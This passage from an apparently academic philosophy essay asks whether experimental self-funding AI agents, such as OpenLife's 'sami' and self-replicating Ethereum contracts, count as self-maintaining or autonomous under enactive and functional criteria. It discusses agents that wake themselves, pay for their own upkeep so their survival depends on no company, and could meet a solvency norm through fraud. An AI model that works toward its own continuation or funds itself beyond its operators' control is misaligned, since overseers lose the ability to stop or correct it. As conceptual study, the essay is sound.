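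The agents contribute very little to their own upkeep. An agent that earns a dollar a day and receives fifteen is more like the chemical reaction that continues because someone keeps pumping in chemicals than like the candle flame.

It is also unclear what the agents are maintaining. If an agent is its files, they would stay on the disk after the money ran out, and a new payment would restart the agent, as charging restarts a robot with a flat battery. If the agent is the activity, it stops at the end of every session, even if money is left, until a timer or a message restarts it.

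The three conditions that Mossio and colleagues set for functions fit the files better than they fit the agent as a whole. An agent's policy file shapes a session and can remain unchanged by it, so it resembles a constraint. The session produces memories, other programs use those memories to revise the policy, and the revised policy shapes later sessions. The system therefore helps make its own files, as C2 requires, and the files do different jobs, which partly satisfies C3.

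C1 is the weak point. The files help to maintain the agent only if they help it save or earn money, and so far people have paid nearly all its costs. Unlike an enzyme, a file would still exist a year later if no session rewrote it. The rewriting loop also leaves out the servers and model weights that run each session. Masumori and colleagues describe the rewriting of files as a limited "self-reconstructive loop" and do not claim closure or autopoiesis for OpenLife.

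The enactive conditions for agency are individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply them to ChatGPT and conclude that it isn't an agent, because it doesn't sustain itself and its goals come from outside. They concede that a language model comes closer to being the source of what it does when software lets it act on its own earlier output. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), which appeared several months after OpenLife, still relies on their conclusion that language models lack autonomy.

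The OpenLife agents meet the asymmetry condition better than ChatGPT does, since they can start projects without a request and choose when to wake. They don't clearly meet the individuality condition. The silhouette scores show that the agents write about different things, but not that an agent's own activity separates it from its surroundings. In sami's case, the researchers set that boundary when they decided which files and programs made up the agent.

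The agents have one advantage over Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cell with respect to normativity. The cell swam the same way whatever state its metabolism was in, while an OpenLife agent can read its balance and change what it does. But how the agent responds to its balance depends on the model's training and on what people have told it about running out of money. If they had told it that spending everything by Friday was good, the same low balance might count as progress.

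The researchers also set the limit. An agent stops at zero dollars because they wrote that rule, and they could let the balance fall to minus $100 without changing anything else about the agent. The simulated cell, by contrast, dies below a certain concentration because of its chemistry.

Selected-effects accounts require a history of selection, and OpenLife's agents have little. None of the six was copied from an earlier successful agent, and the allowance kept even the worst earners running. The contents of the policy files might still have functions on Garson's broader account, because the software promotes only changes that recur across episodes. If an agent kept a rule about writing from its own experience because the rule brought it readers, attracting readers would be the rule's function. The researchers haven't yet measured how well the promotion process works.

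Selection plays a larger part in an earlier project. In *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024) describe programs they built in 2022 for Ethereum, a shared computer network where every operation costs some of its currency, Ether. Each program holds its own Ether and a set of "genes" that determine a branching, coloured picture. It sells digital tokens linked to the picture, and when it has earned enough, it makes a mutated copy of itself. Programs whose pictures sell well should therefore leave more copies.

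If a colour spread because buyers liked it, attracting buyers would be its function, much as attracting bees is the function of a flower's colour. The buyers wouldn't have given it that function, since they were only choosing a picture. The researchers ran the system on a test network, where it reached 225 programs, but they don't report which features spread or why.

Even a clear case of selection wouldn't show that the programs had anything at stake. A program that runs out of Ether can no longer act or copy itself, but its code stays on the network. A program with Ether still can't act entirely by itself, because on Ethereum a person's account has to start each transaction. The programs therefore pay people slightly more than it costs to call them.

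### If an agent paid its own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes when an agent would fund itself. Its expected revenue over some period, E[R], has to cover its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are for running the model, using other tools and services, renting computers, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts. If sami's costs matched its allowance, it would need to sell three $5 books a day to cover them, before fees.

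If Sami managed this and the researchers ended its allowance, its work would pay for all its upkeep. Bickhard would then have much more reason to call it self-maintaining, and there would be a stronger case that its files meet C1. Unlike a model whose sales pay for its upkeep, Sami would also keep the money itself, so whether it continued would not depend on a company's profits.

The agent would still depend on others to make its hardware. That isn't a decisive objection, because most people buy their bread instead of growing wheat. But a person's own body turns the bread into muscle and skin, while suppliers do all the work of running the agent. Paying them would therefore not help the agent meet C2 for its servers or its weights.

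People would also still define what counted as the agent's death, whereas a bacterium whose membrane has dissolved is dead however anyone defines the word. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built a very small neural network that has to pay a "metabolic" charge at each step it records on a public blockchain. Suzuki counts it as alive while its secret key is valid, its record keeps advancing and its account is above zero, and calls this an engineering definition. Whoever runs the host computer can still halt the agent even when it has plenty of money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* makes the same point about agents that can pay their bills but depend on one host.

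An agent's death could be made just as final. Suppose a hosting company deletes the files of any customer who is 30 days behind with payments, and an agent has no other copy. If the agent doesn't earn enough, it will be gone for good. The company's choice of this rule doesn't settle whose norm it is, any more than the chemists' choices do for their bacterium. It matters more that the agent's files would last if the company did nothing, whereas a starving bacterium falls apart on its own.

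Even if this dependence were enough to create a norm, the norm would only require the agent to stay solvent. An agent that made $15 a day from fraud would meet it as well as one that made the same amount from an honest book.
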